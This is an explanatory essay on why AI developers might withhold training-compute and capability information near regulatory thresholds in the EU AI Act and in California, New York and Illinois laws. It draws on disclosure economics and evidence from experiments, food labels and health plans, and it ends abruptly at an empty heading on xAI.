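# When AI developers will withhold capability information near regulatory lines

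## The legal lines and what developers must report

Governments regulate the most powerful AI models largely through thresholds. A developer that trains a model above a set size takes on legal duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting accidents, while a developer below that size has few duties or none. The developer holds most of the facts that determine which duties apply. Outsiders rarely know how much computation went into a model, what the developer's own tests found, or whether it has a stronger unreleased model. *Capability information* means facts like these about how powerful a model is or what went into it. A developer near a threshold may avoid legal duties by withholding this information.

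Economists have studied for decades why firms withhold information about themselves. Their explanations lead to different predictions about how a firm close to a regulatory line will behave. They also suggest different remedies, because a disclosure rule that addresses one reason for withholding may do nothing about another. Before applying these explanations to AI developers, we need to know where the lines are and what a developer must disclose after crossing one.

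### Training compute

Most of the lines use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. For today's language models a standard approximation gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for those models the formula includes only the active parameters.

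Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 2.4×10^25 FLOP

The training run would use 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 2.4 times the EU threshold of 10^25 and about a quarter of California's threshold of 10^26. It would cross the EU threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens, less than halfway through. The developer would need about 83 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold with the same number of active parameters.

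One can also estimate a run's compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they actually reach. Suppose an outsider learns that a company ran 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, for 15 days. If the chips reached 35 per cent of their peak, the run used about 9.1×10^24 FLOP, which is under the European line. At 45 per cent, it used about 1.2×10^25, which is over the line. So even a well-informed outsider may be unable to tell which side a model is on, but the company can read the number off its own logs.

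### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and places the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk" ("provider" is the Act's term for a developer that puts a model on the EU market). These providers must evaluate the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that bring it into this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

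Under the EU AI Act's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. The two-week period can therefore start before training does. In its published answers to providers' questions, the Commission expects them to estimate their compute before a large run begins, since reserving that much hardware requires planning. Providers may choose how to calculate their compute, but they must include what they used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible.

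A provider over the line can contest the classification by showing that its model is, exceptionally, not in the same class as the most advanced ones. Safety measures do not help its case, because in the Commission's view they mitigate a risk that the model still presents. The law firm note Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act* quotes the Commission's guidelines on what such a provider should submit: actual or forecast benchmark results and, preferably, the architecture, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training techniques. The duties apply while the Commission decides. A provider that wants to leave the regime must therefore disclose more, and the only capability information that helps it is evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

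The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It may also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it. Unless the Commission designates the model, a provider below the threshold does not have to notify it.

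The threshold appears not to have changed, although the Commission can amend it without new legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating it and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. The EU did amend the AI Act in May 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), those amendments addressed problems such as missing technical standards and the slow set-up of national authorities.

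Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. There is no sign of an official list as of early December 2026, and *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission's August announcement that enforcement had begun, does not mention one. This gap matters because the list would be the public's main way of learning which providers have models over the line. The only document every provider must publish about how a model was made is a summary of its training content. Providers give the rest of the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, or to companies that build on the model.

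Enforcement has nevertheless begun. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, restrict or recall the model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the AI Office sent on 24 August with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission confirmed the requests but did not publish the full list of recipients, according to Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

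The same commentary points to a possible gap in the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so a developer may have no obligations for a very powerful model that stays in the laboratory. The Commission narrows this gap by treating internal use as placing on the market, at least where the model is essential to a product or service for third parties in the EU or affects people's rights there. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only to speed up its own research, which is also the kind of model outsiders know least about.

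### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that uses 9×10^25 operations on the first stage and 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold, or starts to train one, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

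Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model that includes the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage such risks. The required contents do not include training compute, and the law does not require developers to tell the state that a model has passed 10^26. A company reveals that it is covered by the law when it publishes these documents.

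The most sensitive material goes to the state in confidence. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, by default every three months. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days of discovery. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law, and from 2027 the public gets only an annual, anonymized summary of incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, shows that legislators dropped independent audits from the bill, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, made the internal-use assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

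That penalty applies per violation and only to large developers, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In the EU, by contrast, a company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A March 2026 amendment brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue-based one. The compute and revenue thresholds now match California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds one requirement that California's law lacks: a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with an office of the Department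 of Financial Services. The statement must give the company's identity, addresses, major owners and contacts. By filing, a developer in effect tells the state that it is over both the compute and revenue thresholds.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Huxiu singles out two features: the law expressly lists development among the activities that trigger it, and it requires an annual third-party audit. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), and are the first that any American state requires of large frontier developers.

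The table shows who receives each kind of capability information under the three laws with the most detailed public record.

| Information | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a developer is over the line | Commission, within two weeks; public list due | Public can infer it from the framework | State office, through the disclosure statement |
| Training compute | Commission, as evidence in the notification | No duty to report a figure | Not among the listed contents, though the office may require more |
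| Test and risk-assessment results for released models | AI Office, on request | Public, in summary | Public, in summary |
| Risks from internal use | Only where internal use counts as placing on the market | State office, in confidence | State office, in confidence |
| Serious incidents | Authorities | State office, in confidence, within 15 days | State office, in confidence, within 72 hours |

None of the laws in the table requires a developer to tell the public how much compute it used. Companies that publish the figure do so voluntarily.

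### Silence, restraint and ignorance

A developer whose plans bring it near a line has three possible responses, and they can look identical from outside.

A developer can cross a regulatory line without disclosing it. In the EU, this breaches the duty to notify. California does not require notification, so a developer there would instead break the law by failing to publish a framework or a transparency report.

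The developer in the earlier example can stay just under the European threshold by cutting its training text from 20 trillion tokens to 8 trillion, which lowers its training compute to 9.6×10^24 FLOP. This is legal and the developer hides nothing, but the model learns from less text.

A developer can also avoid learning what its model can do. It would struggle to avoid knowing how much compute it uses, because it schedules and pays for its hardware, but it can much more easily skip capability evaluations. A developer that never tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon has no result to report. California's duty to send summaries covers "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so a company that assesses less has less to send. The company's published framework limits this, because it must describe how the company assesses internal risks and the company must comply with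 it, but the company also writes the framework. For incidents, California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company there gains less by declining to conclude that one has.

If no developer announces a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP, developers could be staying silent, staying below the line, or choosing not to find out. A duty to disclose would affect each response differently. It would apply directly to silence, but it would give a developer that stays below the line no reason to change course. It could even make ignorance more attractive, because the company would have to report whatever it learned.

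### What outsiders can check

Much of the economics of disclosure assumes *verifiable disclosure*, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot falsify it because others can check it. An audited revenue figure nearly meets this standard. Economists call statements that can't be checked, such as a company's assurance that it takes safety seriously, *cheap talk*. The difference matters because listeners can draw firm conclusions from a refusal to show proof only if the speaker had proof.

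Outsiders can check some capability information but not all of it. Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark and compare the score with the developer's claim. If the developer releases the model's weights, anyone can count its parameters. Outsiders can't count the training tokens in the same way, so no one can verify a compute figure without inspecting the developer's records. For an unreleased model, outsiders can't check even the benchmark scores.

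Laws can make a claim more credible by punishing lies. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban does not obviously cover a claim about training compute alone. California's legislators recognized that verification could be a problem, and they required the state's Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the definitions each year, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. The $500 million revenue test is easier for outsiders to verify than the compute threshold.

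In Europe, the Commission has the legal power to check a provider's figures but may lack the capacity to do so. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the Commission's limited resources and its plan to draw on outside scientists and specialist safety firms. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, signed by civil society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others. The signatories object that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. Until it does, the Commission can check a provider's notification but may not, and the provider has to guess how likely a check is.

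### Who is listening

Whether a developer wants to reveal that its model is powerful depends on who will find out. Customers generally welcome the news because a more capable model does more of their work. Investors do too because they expect capability to bring revenue, although some will subtract the cost of compliance and possible lawsuits. Rivals also welcome it, but they benefit at the developer's disadvantage. They can learn from a compute figure how much compute a given level of performance takes, and from news of an unreleased model that a result is achievable. Regulators may value the information, but their attention brings the developer duties, questions and possibly fines.

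A safety incident can reveal that a model is powerful, as a record benchmark score can, but it worries customers and investors instead of pleasing them.

A developer can only partly separate these audiences by choosing how to disclose information. A confidential notification informs the Commission but not rivals. A model card, the document published with a model to describe its abilities, tests and risks, reaches everyone, as does a public boast about the size of a training run. A developer that wants customers to know it has passed 10^25 FLOP therefore cannot hide this from the Commission, which may designate any model with systemic risk that it learns of without a notification.

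## The case that developers will disclose without being forced

Two economics papers from 1981 give a reason to expect that developers will often disclose their training compute or test results without being legally required to, even when the facts are awkward. If the audience treats silence as bad news, a firm gains nothing by withholding, so nearly every firm discloses. Economists call this process *unraveling*. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, worked it out for a seller and its customers. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, used a more general setting that also covers regulation. In his "persuasion games", an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, tries to sway a decision-maker, such as a buyer or a regulator, by choosing which data to show.

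### How silence unravels

Suppose many firms sell products whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Each firm knows its own quality and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing. Buyers know the overall range but can't tell the silent firms apart.

If every firm is silent, buyers expect a quality of 50 and pay 50. A firm with quality 80 loses 30 by staying silent, so it proves its quality, as does every other firm above 50. The firms that are still silent range in quality from 0 to 50. Buyers work this out and pay only 25 for a product of unstated quality, so the firms between 25 and 50 prove their quality too.

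| Round | Quality of the silent firms | Price a silent firm gets | Firms that now speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | 25 | 25 to 50 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 to 25 |
| 4 | 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 to 12.5 |
| 7 | 0 to 1.56 | 0.78 | 0.78 to 1.56 |

After seven rounds, fewer than one firm in a hundred is still silent, and the process has no stopping point above zero. The *disclosure cutoff*, c, is the quality at which a firm is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. The silent firms range in quality from 0 to c, and buyers pay their average, c/2. A firm at the cutoff gets c if it discloses and c/2 if it doesn't, and these are equal only when c is zero.

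The argument works for any spread of quality. If the silent firms differ, the best of them is above their average, so it always gains by disclosing. Firms and buyers can also work through the rounds in their heads, and then all the firms disclose at once.

Grossman reached the same result without averages. In his example, a seller has a box that could contain anything from 0 to 100 apples, and the buyer knows that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". For the same reason, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. Vague but true statements don't help the seller, since the buyer assumes the worst that fits the words.

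Grossman models a monopolist that deals with each customer only once, a case he chose because it gives a seller the most reason to mislead. His result therefore doesn't depend on competition or reputation. This matters for AI, where a handful of companies release new models that outsiders have had little time to learn about.

Milgrom's salesman has several pieces of data and may hide any of them but may not misreport them. A buyer could decide to ignore everything the salesman says, and then the salesman would have no reason to say anything useful. Milgrom excludes this outcome because a buyer who receives a relevant report does better by using it. In every equilibrium that remains, the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase, and the buyer treats him with "extreme skepticism".

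He also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable results, up to the number the buyer can take in, and the buyer assumes that each missing result is no better than the worst one shown. Something similar could apply to a model card. If a developer ran 40 comparable tests for dangerous abilities and published ten, a skeptical reader would assume that the other 30 looked no safer than the least reassuring of the ten, without knowing the actual results.

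### What the argument needs

A condition of this argument is that the firm has the information and the audience knows that it does. Milgrom's version makes a strong assumption here, that the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested relaxing that assumption but did not pursue the idea. Training compute comes close to meeting the condition, but test results don't, because an outsider can't easily tell a hidden result from a test the developer never ran.

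Grossman's theorem also requires disclosure to be free, as he acknowledged. Publishing a figure that helps rivals puts a developer at a disadvantage, so disclosure isn't free even if the publishing itself costs nothing.

The audience must be able to verify what the firm says. Buyers can check a box of apples, but outsiders mostly can't check a developer's compute figures. Grossman's partial solution is that a seller that can't prove its product is good can offer a warranty against an event both sides can observe later, such as a breakdown. Buyers will be suspicious of a seller that offers less than full cover. A developer could similarly agree in advance to pay a large penalty if an inspector ever finds that it used more compute than it declared. A developer below the line could sign this at almost no expected cost, while one above the line would be taking a serious risk. But this only works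 if an inspection is possible.

Finally, the audience has to draw the right conclusion from silence and act on it, which requires knowing whether the firm wants to look better or worse than it is. In the basic model every firm wants to look better, so the audience can treat silence as bad news. The American health plans studied in Jung (2010), *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets*, did not always want to look better. (An HMO, or health maintenance organization, is an insurer that restricts which doctors its members can see.) A plan known for good care may attract sick people, who cost more to insure, so it may hide good news, and silence is then no longer a reliable sign of bad news. Jung found that unraveling brought out much of the information but not all of it, and that the prospect of attracting high-risk members gave plans a reason to withhold it.

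If all the conditions hold, a law that requires disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. Grossman drew this conclusion and also argued that a broad duty to disclose can do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits over an omitted fact disclose so much that buyers can no longer find what matters. He told readers to treat this policy advice with "extreme caution", because disclosure is often costly.

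Grossman wrote in a footnote that a buyer who cares about a few specific facts can ask for them and infer the answer from a refusal. A disclosure law seems to help when product quality is so vague that the buyer doesn't know what to ask. Training compute is a single number, so a regulator knows what to request. Dangerous capabilities are closer to the vague case, because an outsider may not think to ask about an ability that nobody expected the model to have. So even on Grossman's reasoning, the case for a legal duty to disclose is stronger for capabilities than for compute.

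### When the audience is a regulator

A buyer wants high quality, but high capability is bad news for a regulator because a more powerful model calls for more oversight. The unraveling therefore starts with the developers of the least capable models.

Suppose ten developers have each trained a large model. A regulator knows from chip sales that about six of the models are above 10^25 FLOP and four are below, but not which ones. If all ten developers stay silent, the regulator thinks each has a 60 per cent chance of being over the line and has good reason to question them all. The four below the line can avoid this by proving how much compute they used. The regulator then knows that the other six are over.

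The unraveling takes only one step here, rather than the many in the example with prices, because the line divides models into just two groups. A developer with a model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP has the same duties as one at 9×10^25, so it gains nothing by proving that it is barely over the line. The regulator learns from silence that a model is over the line but not how far over. If the regulator watched larger models more closely, the unraveling would continue. The developer at 1.1×10^25 would disclose its figure to distinguish itself from one at 2×10^25, and so on up to the largest. If a developer said only "less than 5×10^25", the regulator should assume a figure just under 5×10^25, as with the seller who said "at least six" apples.

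The EU already takes this skeptical approach to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If the provider submits no evidence to the contrary, the model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Below the threshold, silence hurts a provider only if the Commission suspects that the model is actually above it, or is powerful enough to designate anyway.

If the theory is right, developers below a line will volunteer proof that they are below it, and a regulator can treat those who don't as being over. A company that trained a small model on a few dozen chips doesn't need to prove anything, because nobody suspects it of reaching 10^25 FLOP. A company at 9×10^24 has the most to gain from disclosing, because outsiders estimating its compute from its hardware could easily put it over the line. Compute figures should therefore be especially common just below a line and scarce just above it. If companies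 just below are as quiet as companies just above, at least one of the theory's conditions has failed.

A buyer who doubts a product can immediately pay less for it, but a regulator that suspects a silent company of being over a regulatory line usually needs evidence before it can impose a duty or a fine. Silence therefore hurts the company only if the regulator follows up with a question or an inspection.

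### Do people read silence as bad news?

Several researchers have tested the theory, most directly in the laboratory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't revealed. They also asked both sides what they believed about each other. A laboratory game can ensure that the sender has the information and remove the costs of disclosing it, so the main thing that can still go wrong is the receiver's inference.

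Unraveling was incomplete. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, which fits the first rounds of unraveling but not the last ones. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they had repeated feedback. Senders withheld information because they correctly judged that they would benefit from doing so. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

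An example shows how this stops the process. Suppose the sender has a number from 1 to 5 and earns more the higher the receiver guesses. If receivers respond to silence with a guess of 2, a sender with a 3, 4 or 5 does better by disclosing it. A sender with a 1 gains by hiding it, and a sender with a 2 does equally well either way. If both stay silent, the average hidden number is 1.5, so receivers overestimate it by half a point and the sender with a 1 still benefits from silence.

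The same thing happens in the market with qualities from 0 to 100. Let a share s of buyers be naive and always value a silent firm at 50, while the rest correctly value it at the average of the silent group, c/2. If the price is the average of the two valuations, the disclosure cutoff solves

c = 50s + (1 − s) × c/2, which gives c = 100s / (1 + s).

With no naive buyers, the cutoff is zero and every firm discloses. If a fifth of buyers are naive, the cutoff is about 17. If half are naive, it is about 33, so a third of firms stay silent. Most firms still disclose when a few buyers are naive, but the worst firms benefit from staying silent, and those are the firms a regulator would most want to hear from.

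The finding about feedback is probably the most important one for a regulator. A player who learns the hidden number after each round can discover that silent senders had low numbers. A regulator learns the truth about a silent developer only if it investigates. The EU's AI Office began making formal requests only in August, so it has had little chance to learn what silence from an AI company usually means.

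### Salad dressings and health plans

Markets outside the laboratory show much the same pattern. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used label information and supermarket scanner data on sales to compare American salad dressings before and after a federal law required nutrition labels on most foods. Before the law, when labeling was voluntary and makers could do it credibly and cheaply, every low-fat dressing had a label, while most of the higher-fat ones didn't.

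So far this supports the theory, but the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content. In a full unraveling, the makers of moderately fatty dressings would have labelled them to avoid being confused with the fattest. When labels became compulsory, the fattest dressings lost significant sales. If shoppers had already assumed that an unlabelled dressing was as fatty as possible, they would have learned nothing new from the label. Cost and credibility were not serious obstacles, so the condition that most clearly failed was that shoppers assume the worst about unlabelled dressings.

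Health plans are a harder case because disclosure sometimes costs money. Jin's *Competition and disclosure incentives* examines American HMOs in the 1990s, when an independent body, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, offered them voluntary accreditation. The application fee was $10,000, and preparing for the review cost another $20,000 to $90,000. By the end of 1998 only 36 per cent of plans had applied, although they covered 69 per cent of HMO patients. The committee also published standard measures of care and patient satisfaction. It charged plans nothing for this, but only about 30 per cent took part in the public release each year from 1996 to 1998.

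In the simplest version of the theory, a firm's decision to disclose doesn't depend on how many competitors it has. But after allowing for differences in cost and demand, Jin found that plans in more competitive markets were less likely to disclose, even though the earliest disclosures came from the most competitive areas. Both findings fit a market in which a plan discloses to stand out from its rivals, and gains less from doing so once some of them have disclosed too. So accreditation doesn't meet the theory's condition that disclosure is free, and the effect of competition shows that the basic model also leaves out how firms react to each other.

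Jin also describes how disclosure can harm a whole industry. A cigarette maker with a less addictive product may prefer not to advertise this, because doing so reminds smokers that all cigarettes are addictive. An AI developer could face a similar problem if it announces that its model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, because the public also learns that such models might.

The clearest evidence on the health plans comes from those that disclosed and then stopped. *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure* (McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2002) followed 329 plans that published their quality scores in 1997. The next year, 161 of them (49 per cent) withdrew. Of the 292 plans that published in 1998, 67 (23 per cent) had withdrawn by 1999. In the first period, the odds of withdrawing were 3.6 times as high for plans in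 the bottom third for quality as for plans in the top third, and in the second they were 5.7 times as high. The differences in care were large, with top-third plans in the 1997 group having fully immunized about 75 per cent of their 13-year-old members on average, against 32 per cent for bottom-third plans.

Just over half of the plans that withdrew still sent their scores to the committee but refused to let it publish them. They had already paid to collect the data and were reporting it under the committee's standard rules, so neither ignorance nor the cost of collection can explain why they kept it from the public. They probably feared another low score and expected little harm from silence, as McCormick and colleagues suggest. Until shortly before the study, a plan could refuse publication and remain fully eligible for accreditation. Many employers offered only one plan, and even large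 employers made limited use of quality data. The condition that failed was again the audience's response, even though some of the audience were professional purchasers.

Withdrawals also distorted the public record. Weak plans were more likely to drop out, so the published average could rise while care stayed the same or got worse. A table of AI training compute built only from voluntary disclosures could mislead in the same way, with errors that depend on which developers chose not to disclose.

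### An experiment with AI systems

The studies so far concern food, insurance and abstract numbers. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 participants choose among AI systems whose quality they might not be able to see. Each participant made 30 decisions, ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer each one themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Every correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about $0.10.

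The experimenters varied the number of bad systems (three, six or nine out of ten) and how much participants could see. Some saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which exposed two-thirds of the bad systems but made the remaining third look as good as the good ones. Another group, in the market with nine bad systems, also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which let them identify the one good system with certainty.

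The accuracy label helped people choose better systems, though it did not make them hand over more decisions. It raised earnings by about 36 coins per ten-decision task when there were three bad systems, and by about 24 when there were six. When there were nine, the label's gain of 8 coins was too small to distinguish from chance, while full disclosure raised earnings by about 91 coins.

In the market with nine bad systems, four of the ten systems had a high accuracy label, and three of those four were bad. A participant who picked one of the four at random would get a correct answer about 34 per cent of the time, while earlier studies suggest that people get 50 to 60 per cent right alone. Participants with labels could have worked this out, because they could see six systems with low accuracy labels and the chance that a bad system had a high label was public. Yet overall, participants in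 the groups with no disclosure and with accuracy labels still handed over about a third of their decisions in this market. Without labels, participants overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates didn't improve much over the 30 decisions despite feedback on individual outcomes.

Under full disclosure, participants who could identify a system that was right 90 per cent of the time used it for only 57.7 per cent of decisions, and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned. In such a market, a seller with a good system would get a smaller reward for disclosing than the theory assumes. The smaller reward would matter if disclosing had any downside for the seller, because only without one would any reward be enough.

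The experimenters, not the sellers, set the level of disclosure in this experiment, so the results can't show whether the makers of good systems would have disclosed voluntarily. They show only how the audience responded, and there the condition failed because people inferred too little from missing information and made too little use of good news when they had it.

### Would a regulator do better?

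Unlike a shopper, a regulator has a small number of companies to watch, a professional staff and, in the EU, the power to demand the missing figure. It may well understand that a silent company near the line is probably over it, but it is less certain to act on that belief. The committee that accredited health plans knew exactly which plans were hiding their scores from the public, because many of them had sent it the scores, and for years it did not penalize plans for hiding them.

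The theory assumes that disclosure is free, so it holds even if the regulator doesn't question every silent company. A small chance of an unwelcome inquiry is enough to make a developer at 9×10^24 FLOP prefer to prove its figure. But if the regulator never asks, that developer gains nothing by disclosing. It may stay silent alongside companies over the line, and the regulator can no longer tell them apart.

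## The case that rivals are the reason for silence

Grossman's theorem applies only when disclosure is costless, but a developer that publishes its training compute may help its rivals catch up. Economists call the resulting loss to the firm a *proprietary cost*. A developer facing this cost may stay silent even when the information is favorable and everyone draws the right conclusion from its silence.

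### Verrecchia's model

The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia worked out the consequences in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). A manager knows what the firm is worth and wants investors to pay as much as possible for it. The manager can prove the value or say nothing, but proof now costs the firm a fixed amount, c. (In the earlier market c stood for the disclosure cutoff. Here the cutoff is t.)

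Let the firm's value, x, fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. A firm that discloses ends up with x − c, and a silent firm gets whatever investors think a silent firm is worth. Disclosing pays only if x − c is at least that much. If every firm below t stays silent, the silent firms are worth t/2 on average and investors pay t/2 for each of them. A firm exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

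t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

A cost of 0.2 therefore puts the cutoff at 0.4, and the lowest 40 per cent of firms stay silent. Investors pay only 0.2 for a silent firm worth 0.3 because they can't tell it from worse ones. Proving its value would leave it with 0.1, so it accepts the low price. In Grossman's model this firm would have disclosed, and the unraveling would have continued. With a cost of 0.05, only a tenth of firms stay silent. At 0.5 or above, no firm gains by disclosing, because even the best would keep no more than the 0.5 that investors pay for an average firm.

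Firms and investors in Verrecchia's model make no mistakes. Investors already value silent firms correctly on average, so more skepticism would not bring out any more information. By contrast, the players in Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory game overestimated silent senders, and feedback could correct them.

The cutoff also depends on how precise the information is. Richardson (2001), in a note also titled *Discretionary Disclosure*, explains a later result of Verrecchia's: withholding precise information hurts a firm more, so the cutoff falls and more firms disclose. Training compute is a fairly precise number, while a capability evaluation gives only a rough idea of what a model can do. If both cost the same to disclose, we should expect developers to withhold evaluations more often.

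Proprietary costs can fade, too. Verrecchia suggested this as a reason firms delay some disclosures instead of withholding them for good. A figure that helps a rival plan its next model today may be useless to it in two years.

The fixed cost of disclosure is the least realistic part of the model for AI. It leads the strongest firms to disclose and the weakest to stay silent, but rivals can learn far more from a leading developer than from one that is behind. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) links the cost to the manager's private information, so a manager with a greater information advantage also faces a higher cost of disclosure.

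Now suppose the leaders have more to lose. Disclosure costs 0.6 for firms worth more than 0.8 and nothing for the rest, whose methods everyone already knows. All the leaders now stay silent, because even a firm worth 1 would keep only 0.4 after disclosing, while investors pay about 0.43 for a silent firm, the average value of those that stay silent. Firms worth less than about 0.43 also stay silent, and those in between disclose. An outsider who hears nothing from a developer can't tell whether it is far ahead or far behind.

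### New entrants and existing rivals

Whether competition makes firms quieter depends on what their silence achieves. *Financial Disclosure Policy in an Entry Game* (Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, 1990) models an incumbent firm whose disclosures reach both investors and a company that is considering entering the market. Disclosing good news raises the incumbent's share price but also encourages the other company to enter.

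Suppose the incumbent is worth 100 if its market is good and 40 if it is poor, and that a new competitor would halve either value. The newcomer enters if it thinks the market is more likely to be good than poor. If everyone initially puts the chance of a good market at 30 per cent, the newcomer stays out when the incumbent is silent, and investors pay 58 for the firm. An incumbent in a good market says nothing, because revealing this would bring the newcomer in and reduce the firm's value to 50.

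If the chance of a good market rises to 70 per cent, the newcomer enters even when the incumbent is silent, and investors pay only 41. An incumbent in a good market does better by proving it and getting 50, so everyone would infer from silence that the market is poor. Darrough and Stoughton concluded that the threat of entry can encourage disclosure when outsiders are already optimistic or can enter cheaply.

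AI developers are closer to the optimistic case. Everyone knows that large language models are worth building, so no developer can keep others out by hiding that its own model is good. It can still hide how it made the model. An established rival with chips and experienced staff can use those details quickly, so c is larger for a developer with strong competitors.

### OpenAI's reasons for silence about GPT-4

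In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count and training compute. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, from March 2023, omitted the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the dataset construction and the training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that month that competition was the more important reason.

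OpenAI was selective about what it omitted. It plotted how its models' loss fell as training compute rose, but it set GPT-4's compute to 1 and showed the smaller models' compute as fractions of that. Readers could see that performance was predictable without learning how much compute GPT-4 took. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that wants to impress investors and customers while giving rivals little useful information.

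Safety is harder to separate from competition as a reason for withholding how a model was built, since publishing those details helps careless developers as much as careful ones. Either reason would still allow a developer to tell a few trusted outsiders. OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh safety and competition against the scientific value of openness.

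The GPT-4 report's date supports the rivalry explanation. President Biden's executive order, which introduced a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, came more than seven months later, and EU negotiators agreed on their threshold in December 2023. OpenAI may have expected some kind of regulation, but neither compute threshold existed yet, so it could not have been trying to avoid one. Competition had clearly grown between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

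### xAI's challenge to California's data law

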